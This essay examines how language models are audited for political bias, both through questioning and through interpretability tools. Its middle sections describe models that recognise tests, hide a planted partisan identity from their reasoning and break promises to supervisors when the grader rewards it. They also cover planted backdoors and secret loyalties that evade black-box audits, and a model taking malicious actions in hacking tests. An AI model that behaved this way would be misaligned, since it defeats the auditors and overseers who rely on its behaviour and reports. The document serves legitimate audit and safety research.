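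The persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic answers and 93 per cent in answers about society, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent of either. The persona's share is high partly because the researchers wrote personas that covered the whole political range. When an earlier study by Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, the choice of model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation. Such percentages depend on what the tester chose to vary. Still, the small figure for the models shows that none of the seven held rigidly to its default.

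It's also easy to misjudge whether a model adopts left-wing or right-wing positions more readily. Suppose a model starts at 60 on an economic scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left). A left-wing persona moves it 35 points to 95, and a right-wing persona moves it 50 points to 10. The right-wing persona moves it further, but the left-wing persona brings it closer to the end of the scale. The real models behaved much like this. Radical right-wing economic prompts moved them by an average of 52 points and radical left-wing ones by 38, but they finished 11 points from the right-wing target and 8 from the left-wing one. Models reported as "easier to push right" may simply have started on the left.

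Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the most radical left-wing persona than with a milder one. Bućan and colleagues argue that limits like this matter more than a model's default, because a deployer can change the default with a prompt but can't remove the limit without retraining. Their answer format may hide some limits, though, since picking "strongly agree" commits a model to much less than arguing for a position does.

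Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, used essays to look for the limits of the positions a model will express. They borrowed the idea of the *Overton window*, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. They told 27 models to adopt each of eight extreme political personas and write a short essay on each statement in the Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. Each model's eight resulting positions mark out an area on the compass, and the size of that area is the model's window.

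DeepSeek-R1's window covered about 1 per cent of the compass, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's covered 67 per cent. Gemini's default position was well into the left-libertarian quarter, so a model can lean clearly and still argue for many other views. Such a model may be more useful for a writing app than a centrist one that can't argue for other views. Newer models from several companies had wider windows but often leaned further left by default.

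Most of the models didn't produce extreme authoritarian positions in these essays, but all seven models that answered a questionnaire under a hardline authoritarian persona did. Training against such views probably has more chance to take effect in essays, but the two studies also used different models and personas. A narrow window doesn't prove a restriction, because a weak model may just be bad at playing a role. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as unwilling or unable.

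### Asking people of different politics

A tester can also ask people with different political views, rather than another model, to grade the answers. The score then measures how slanted the answers seem to those people. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Because both parties saw it, the finding is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. The study also found that more users trusted many of the models when they were prompted to be more neutral. This is consistent with the experiment by Stray, Yang and colleagues, in which balanced answers received higher and more even approval.

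Such ratings are a poor check on facts, as the vaccine example showed. They are also expensive, so most large tests still use AI graders.

In a June 2026 comparison for the Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) instead recorded whether answers to political questions contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The questions, put to the models behind popular chatbots, came from a set of more than two dozen that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford wrote to resemble what people might ask. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab that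 is positioned as conservative, leaned left more often than right.

OpenAI had reported near-objective answers to neutral questions eight months earlier, but the Post tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, and counted something different. The length of the answers may also matter. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a brief summary of the Post's article, reports a limit of 30 words per answer. If that's right, the limit worked a little like a forced choice, because 30 words leave hardly any room for two sides. But Gemini still gave both sides, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

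A Forum AI study published a month before the Post's reached a different conclusion about Grok. The researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, but Grok's leaned mostly right. The two findings could both be true because the studies used different questions and methods. Forum AI looked at the direction of the answers it had judged biased, while the Post looked at the arguments in every answer.

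Forum AI reported that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Relying on a poor source would alone count as a failure, so the figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the answers were biased. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error, as did almost 52 per cent of Grok's.

### Detecting a change between versions

A deployer may care less about where a model stands than about whether it has moved since the last check. This is an easier question, because the tester doesn't have to define neutrality. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for the purpose. It works like this:

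1. The tester chooses a few open questions on a sensitive topic, asks the model each one several times and saves the answers.
2. Later, the tester asks the same questions again.
3. A program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averages the embeddings in each batch.
4. The program measures how similar the two averages are.
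5. It then mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again, many times over.

If the model hasn't changed, the real split should look like one of the random ones. The *p-value* is the share of random splits whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If 3 of 1,000 random splits are that dissimilar, the p-value is 0.003. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result counts as evidence of a change.

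The researchers tried this on models whose system prompts they had secretly altered. Some of the new prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered politics in general and did not mention the conspiracy theory. The test correctly classified 95 to 98 per cent of the religious comparisons, 98 to 100 per cent of the conspiracy ones, and all 50 comparisons in an experiment with Grok 4.

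These results are impressive for a method that needs only five questions and no access to the model's internals. But a tester who checks 20 topics every week at the 0.05 threshold should expect about one false alarm a week. The experiments changed system prompts and never retrained a model, so they don't show how well the test detects a change in the weights. The comparisons without a political change used identical prompts, so we don't know whether a harmless change of tone would also set off an alarm. An alarm shows only that the answers differ, and someone still has to read them to find out whether the model's political position has changed or only its tone.

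An average score, however, can stay almost the same while a model's answers change a lot. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the averages were 5.10 and 4.72. Among answers that took a position, scores for those given to strong liberals fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how hard the user had pressed. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted to liberals but still adapted to conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also found, using political quizzes, that Grok had changed while six other chatbots had changed little.

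Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. A deployer who wants to detect such changes has to start saving answers before the first update.

### What a slant does to users

A measurable slant matters more if it changes what people think. Models can persuade people when instructed to. Timoneda cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. Two studies from 2025, by Hause Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that such conversations can also change attitudes to candidates and policies.

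Those experiments tested deliberate persuasion, so their results can't be applied directly to an embedded position, which is usually a faint slant in everyday answers. Bućan and colleagues cite evidence that even a brief exchange with an opinionated AI can shift a user's attitudes, which is closer to what a slanted default might do.

Even a small effect on each person could decide a close vote if a popular model influenced millions of people in the same direction. The effect may be larger on subjects people know little about, or when a model leaves out a fact they have no reason to look for.

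Unequal help with persuasive writing can also affect people who never use the model. Röttger and colleagues, who built IssueBench, cite studies in which texts written by models changed readers' attitudes on a range of issues. If a model writes a strong leaflet for conscription and a weak one against it, the leaflets may change the minds of people who receive them, even if the person who asked for them is not swayed. The recipients have no way of knowing that a model wrote one of the leaflets badly.

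## Why questioning a model cannot settle what it was trained to favour

A black-box audit can show that a model helped one side more than the other on the questions auditors asked. But a public buyer usually wants to know whether the model has any embedded positions, and a regulator may want to know whether the developer put them there on purpose. A model's answers are weak evidence on both points, and better questions only partly fix this.

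### Questions nobody asked

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 political requests and finds no slanted answers. If the true rate of slanted answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A product that answers a million such requests a day could still give up to about 10,000 slanted answers daily.

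This calculation treats all requests alike, but slant tends to cluster in a few topics. If Thai conscription comes up once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 300 has a 97 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). The model could refuse every request for a leaflet on the subject and still pass the audit. The auditor would need about 30,000 random requests for a 95 per cent chance of including the topic at least once.

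Asking about the right topic may not be enough either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes *covert political bias*, in which a model might, for example, add caveats to only one side's case. Each answer is defensible alone, so the bias shows only across many of them. If a model left out the best argument in 20 per cent of leaflets for conscription and 30 per cent of leaflets against it, a tester would need about 290 leaflets on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The 300 requests meant to cover all of politics would supply about half the leaflets needed for this one comparison.

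A position may also depend on something the auditor didn't vary. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. Testing in more languages helps, but covering 200 topics, ten languages and five kinds of user takes 10,000 queries, even if the auditor tests each combination only once.

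Someone could also choose the condition deliberately by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but that inspecting the training data exposed the planted examples.

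In theory, a backdoor can be impossible to find by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. For a fee, it tells applicants how to alter a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the application contains a valid signature and the model approves it. On other applications, the model behaves like a model without the check. To find even one application that the two models would treat differently, the bank would have to forge a signature, which would take an infeasible amount of computing.

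That proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of modern cryptography does, and that the bank sees only the model's decisions. A second proof covers the case where the bank has the whole model and its training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In this case, the company trains the model normally on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

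Both proofs concern models that sort inputs into categories and a trainer who intends to deceive, so they have little bearing on ordinary political slant. A backdoor that needs a secret key affects only requests where the key holder can insert the trigger. A slant that reaches ordinary voters has to appear in response to ordinary words, which an auditor can also type.

The threat is also smaller if an attacker can only add bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor with no prior suspicion would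 not have.

Auditors can get better coverage by choosing topics for their importance instead of at random, asking hundreds of questions about each, and consulting people who know the disputes. A Thai lawyer, for example, will think of questions that an American tester won't. But conditions that nobody has thought of will still go untested.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

People sometimes give different answers to different interviewers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, looked for the same effect in six models. They used the Political Compass Test and survey questions from the Pew Research Center, and changed only how the person asking described themselves. On the 500 Pew questions that most divided the American parties, the models' answers resembled Democrats' answers more than Republicans' this often:

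| How the asker describes themselves | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% of questions |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single phrase moved all six models from one side to the other. When the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI, the results stayed within five percentage points of those with no description of the asker.

Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably questioning them when the prompt didn't say. In 94 per cent of replies the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one this unknown person wanted 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a self-declared progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political audits partly measure how a model adjusts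 its answers to suit an auditor it infers is left-leaning.

This explanation is plausible, but a model that leaned left by default and deferred to conservatives would produce much the same results. Its guess about what the asker wanted might just repeat its default answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real and don't treat the guesses as direct evidence of how the models work. Under either explanation, a single score can't describe a model, because the model can still assume an identity for the asker when none is given.

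Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more likely to be a test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the big American companies did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do.

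Some models say that they are being tested. During a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's politics, the model told the testers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening". Fortune (2025) reported that the testers called the test "somewhat clumsy". A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, the outside organisation that ran those tests, said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

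A lower figure wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found fewer such remarks in GPT-5.6 Sol than in an earlier OpenAI model, but warned that the awareness might only have become less visible. Anthropic likewise describes the awareness of Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

It is less clear how much this awareness matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But the paper also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

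Training can also teach a model to seek high scores from its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer and a model that follows the grader will give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) told these models apart by training two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the two were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

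The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

These versions were not finished products, and the experiment didn't involve politics. But a model might similarly learn that graders reward even-handedness. It would then do well on a paired-prompt test, because the test looks like something a grader would score, but it might be less even-handed when a request looked different.

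Auditors can reduce these effects by varying what the user reveals and by working from real conversations. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and had Astra write only the final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. A political audit could replay conversations that users had agreed to share, but it still couldn't detect awareness that the model never puts into words.

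### Explanations that leave out the cause

Asking a model for its reasons is easy, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this text counts as an explanation only if the answer depends on it and it includes every critical cause of the answer. If someone can rewrite a step without changing the conclusion, the conclusion probably depended little on that step.

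Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause by planting one. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as making "A" the right answer to every worked example in the prompt. Models often followed the cue and then gave other reasons for their answer. Newer models that reason at length do better, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

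A model's stated reasoning can leave out a political influence on its decisions. In an experiment described in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave a model a political identity and told it to keep that identity hidden. The model's reasoning never mentioned the identity, yet the identity influenced its decisions at least as much as it had without the order to hide it. An auditor could therefore read neutral reasoning from a model that was following a partisan instruction, though the experiment doesn't show that models hide their politics without being told to.

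A model's reasoning can also leave out a cause that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a user who asked for an alternate history and called Woodrow Wilson "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. Its knowledge of Wilson had overridden the request, but its reasoning gave no sign of this. A user who noticed the change would have had to guess whether the model was protecting an American president or repeating familiar history.

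The problem persists in recent models. In some of OpenAI's tests on health questions, adding the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so reading only the reasoning would make the problem look worse than it is.

Asking a model outright whether it favours a party is even less useful, because post-training shapes how a model describes itself. A model trained to call itself neutral will do so whether or not the leaflets it writes favour a party.

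An auditor can better test a model's explanation by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model says it refused to write a leaflet because it doesn't write about conscription, the auditor can ask for another against Swiss conscription. If the model writes that one, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. This method works only for causes the auditor thinks of, so the model's written reasoning is still worth reading for ideas. An openly partisan remark in it is a good lead, but the absence of one means little.

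### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose our writing app adds a paragraph in favour of conscription to every leaflet against it. The user would see the same paragraph whether it came from the model's weights, a system prompt in which the software company asks for balance, a filter that rewrites one-sided text, or a web search before writing that returned mostly ministry pages.

Timoneda notes that developers disclose only some of the factors that shape a product's political answers, so outsiders usually can't tell which one is responsible. When Kröger and Barkett secretly altered a model's system prompt, their test detected the change, but the result didn't show whether it came from the prompt or from new weights.

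An auditor who can switch off one component at a time will learn more. If the paragraph disappears when the app stops searching the web, the search results contributed to it. But the model might add the paragraph only when the prompt requires balance and the search results include the ministry's arguments. Removing either would then make the paragraph disappear, and an auditor who tried removing only one would wrongly blame that component alone. Someone testing a finished product from outside may not be able to switch off any components.

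Even if the auditor traced the paragraph to the weights, that wouldn't show that anyone intended it. Højmark and colleagues recall a medical model that was rewarded for correctly detecting pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital took them. Similarly, a developer that rewards caution about violence can end up with a model that avoids criticising violent governments.

A developer's intention is hard to infer because deliberate and accidental restrictions often produce the same answers. In an example with invented numbers, an overseer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a developer deliberately trained its model to protect a certain government. Tests then show that the model refuses to criticise that government. Ordinary safety training can also cause such refusals. If 90 per cent of models with the deliberate training would refuse, and 60 per cent of models without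 it would too, the result should raise the overseer's estimate only to 27 per cent.

An internal instruction ordering the restriction would be far stronger evidence that it was deliberate. If investigators found such an instruction in 30 per cent of deliberate cases and, through some misunderstanding, in 0.1 per cent of the others, finding one would raise the probability of deliberate restriction from 20 per cent to about 99 per cent.

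If a model refuses exactly the topics on a censor's list but answers equally risky questions on neighbouring topics, somebody probably trained that restriction on purpose. It may not have been the model's developer, since a model can pick up refusals by learning from another model's answers. Missing records don't prove the developer innocent, because people can make a decision without writing it down, and a company that never looks for slant won't have any record of finding it.

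### Training data that looks harmless

The training data might seem to offer a way out, since an inspector can search it for slanted text. Waight and colleagues found a good deal of Chinese state-scripted news that way. But data can also pass on a preference that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment has four steps:

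1. The researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a number.
3. The researchers train a *student*, which starts as a copy of the same model, on those numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. When the student learns to imitate them, its other preferences can shift as well. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports related effects when the data consisted of chemical symbols, solutions to maths problems or Python code.

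Zhao and Zhong also found that the student often acquires a different preference from the teacher's. In 75 per cent of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. An inspector who knew exactly what the teacher favoured could therefore still test the student for the wrong preference.

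A preference can also pass from one model to another through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used an AI judge to score a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the student acquired the judge's preference. This is closer to how developers train real products, many of which learn from AI judgments. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was a different model, or had acquired the preference from other data.

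Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. One model named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training and in 50 per cent after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure was only 13 per cent. When the researchers updated all the weights, the effect disappeared.

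Nief and colleagues tested small open models, while Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret. Most of this research concerns animals and colours, but the small models that Liu and colleagues trained picked up a partisan slant from exercises with no political content. It is too early to say how often this happens in commercial training.

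The wider problem doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

Developers can lower the risk by generating data and scores with a model unrelated to the one they are training, and by recording which model produced each item. Those records would let an inspector check the models that produced the data as well as the data itself. Reading the data will still catch openly slanted material, but it can't prove that the rest is harmless.

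### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

These problems weaken a finding of no bias more than a finding of bias. If a model repeatedly writes leaflets for conscription but refuses to write them against it, it treats the two sides differently, even if the auditor tested few topics. But no number of fair answers can prove that the model is always fair, because it may still be biased on another topic, in another language or with another user.

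An audit that flags a model can be much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Suppose half of all models have a hidden position, and an audit flags 30 per cent of those models and 2 per cent of the others. A flagged model has a 94 per cent chance of having a hidden position. A model that passes still has a 42 per cent chance, down from 50 per cent before the audit. If the audit flagged 90 per cent of the models with hidden positions, a pass would lower the chance to about 9 per cent. Auditors can estimate their detection rate by planting positions in test models, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of position they plant.

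The Astra system card gives an example from computer security. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a tempting service that was off limits, though OpenAI warned that this didn't show it would respect every boundary. In a different set of simulated hacking challenges, the UK's AI Security Institute then recorded malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, although Astra often considered that the challenges might be simulated, so its conduct in real systems could differ.

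An audit of many topics will produce some false findings of bias, so an auditor should check any finding with new questions before acting on it. Even a confirmed finding does not show what caused the bias or whether anyone intended it.

When an audit finds no bias, a narrow claim is most useful. An auditor could reasonably report that one version of a model, tested in English and Thai with users who hadn't revealed their politics, agreed to write leaflets for and against conscription at rates that differed by no more than ten percentage points. No audit can support the broader claim that a model has no political bias.

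## Looking inside a model for embedded positions

As a model processes a request, each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A *white-box audit* uses these activations, or the weights that produce them, as well as the model's answers. This could avoid two problems with questioning a model, because activations may contain information that never appears in an answer, and an auditor can compare two models without first guessing which topics to ask about. But the auditor still has to interpret the numbers, and each method of doing so has its own typical error.

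### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts one property of a text from an activation. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for American political ideology in three small open models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They prompted each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations. Political scientists score these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) according to their votes, and the probe had to predict that score:

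predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the numbers in the activation and the θ's are the probe's weights. Training chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (true score − predicted score)² + λ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps stop the probe from memorising its examples. Kim and colleagues fitted each probe to half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. They trained a separate probe for every *attention head*, a component that carries information from one word to another. Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads.

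In each model, the best probe's ranking of the politicians correlated at about 0.85 with the true ranking. With randomly shuffled scores the correlation was about 0.15, so picking the best of a thousand probes doesn't explain the result. The same probes also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, which suggests the models hadn't just memorised the politicians' scores.

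This is good evidence that the models represent a left–right axis, but not that they have an embedded position, because a model needs such an axis to imitate a senator, whatever side it takes by default. An auditor would have to read where the model's ordinary answers fall on the axis, and that reading is less certain. When Kim and colleagues applied the probes to essays on policy issues, they found hints that Mistral leaned conservative. But GPT-4o rated essays from all three models as liberal on average. The two sets of essays may have differed. A probe can also rank texts correctly but put the midpoint in the wrong place, an error that doesn't affect a rank correlation.

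A more common error is to detect a topic instead of a stance. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 2 if a text is about how the army treats recruits and −2 if it is about border defence. The second is 1 if the text opposes conscription and −1 if it supports it. An auditor trains the probe on activists' leaflets, which all discuss recruits, and ministry announcements, which all discuss borders:

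| Text | Activation | True score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists' leaflet about recruits (training) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ministry announcement about borders (training) | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Defence of the army's treatment of recruits (new) | (2, −1) | −1 | 0.6 |
| Argument that conscripts guard borders badly (new) | (−2, 1) | 1 | −0.6 |

Many pairs of weights fit the training texts perfectly. The penalty on large weights selects the smallest pair, which is about 0.4 for the topic and 0.2 for the stance. With these weights, the probe classifies every training text correctly and both new texts incorrectly. If the auditor had included all four kinds of text in equal numbers, the weights would have been close to 0 for the topic and 1 for the stance.

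Left–right probes have a similar problem, because a politician's score combines views on taxes, abortion and much else. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that a single axis can mix separate concepts together. They instead learn several political directions from contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements.

### Steering directions

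A probe's weights also define a direction, which researchers can add to a model's activations while the model writes. This is called *steering*, and researchers use it to test whether the direction affects the answer or is only correlated with it. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 essays on nine issues with different amounts of steering. Steering in the conservative direction made the essays more conservative on average, and the correlation between the amount of steering and the essay's rating was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and only when it changed the early and middle layers.

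Mistaking what a direction can do for what it normally does is a common error. If amplifying a direction makes a model write conservative essays, that shows the model can write them, but strong enough amplification may produce answers the model would never give by itself. To show that the direction shapes ordinary answers, an auditor has to weaken the direction and see whether those answers change.

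### Feature dictionaries

A probe can find only what its training labels describe. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. Researchers collect activations from a large body of text, and the autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called *features*, from which it can rebuild each activation:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly every feature at any given word. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. A person or another model labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. The auditor then runs test prompts through the audited model and reads the labels of the active features.

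These labels are the least reliable part of this method. A feature that responds to leaflets against conscription might represent opposition, leaflets, or just the word "conscript". *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested a dictionary on Chinese models that give false answers about sensitive subjects. A few features seemed to add information, but most were tied to particular words in the text. If a feature about protests becomes active when someone asks about Tiananmen Square, the auditor learns little beyond the topic of the question.

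A dictionary may also have no separate feature for a concept, so the concept's absence from the list of labels doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Comparing two models

*Model diffing* narrows the search to differences between models. Its usual tool is a *crosscoder*, a single feature dictionary that covers two models. Researchers run the same text through both, and each feature gets a separate direction in each model. Because training rewards features that help rebuild both models' activations, an ordinary crosscoder tends to represent concepts as shared even when only one model has them.

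In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the design to avoid this. They divided the dictionary into one part for each model and a third part for both. Features in the first model's part can't help rebuild the second model's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. They trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats.

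Steering gave these results:

| Feature | Found in | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3 8B | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answer about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Strong claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Less censored answers |
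| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts the text but mostly invents it |

The researchers repeated the test for the two ideological features in the first comparison, using 30 prompts at several steering strengths, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The steered models still brought up the Communist Party or the United States when prompts were about other countries, so the features didn't just promote propaganda or national pride in general.

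Qwen's national feature is stronger evidence of an embedded position than Llama's. Suppressing Qwen's feature changed its answers, which means the feature was already affecting them. Llama's answers were balanced to begin with and stayed that way when the researchers suppressed its feature. Llama's feature can produce American boasting, but it didn't seem to be affecting the answers to these prompts.

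The second finding of party alignment is also weaker than it looks. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but that DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B, so it could have inherited the feature from Qwen.

Most of the features the method flagged were false leads. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter. The researchers used automatic labels to pick out worrying features, then tested them by steering. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, their design found more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They think this tradeoff is right for safety work because an auditor can discard false leads but can't investigate features the method missed.

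However, filtering by label again relies partly on guessing what to look for. The researchers expected the ideological features because of earlier work, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

Results also varied between runs. Party alignment appeared in all five and American exceptionalism in four. Narrower features in Qwen, on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained one crosscoder could easily have missed them. Comparing two models also won't reveal a position embedded in both.

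Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Anthropic writes in its summary that they could result from deliberate training decisions or emerge unintentionally from the data. The method shows only that Llama has no matching direction for party alignment, not that it lacks the concept.

Comparing a pretrained model with its finished version could show whether the feature appeared during post-training. However, the researchers had trouble with early attempts at this kind of comparison because the crosscoder produced mirrored features. Anthropic suggests using the tool to check model updates, but an update is often a further-trained copy of the old version, so the same problem might occur.

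*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a dictionary-based method with a cheaper one, in which a language model describes the behavioural differences in plain words. The two performed comparably, and the cheaper method usually found broader patterns of behaviour. Such patterns may be more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has become more favourable to one side.

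### Turning activations into text

The newest tools translate activations into sentences. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the audited model trained further to answer questions about activations. The training questions have known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which words came next. An auditor could give the oracle an activation from our conscription leaflet and ask which side the model favours. The oracle will answer, but it may be generalising far beyond its training.

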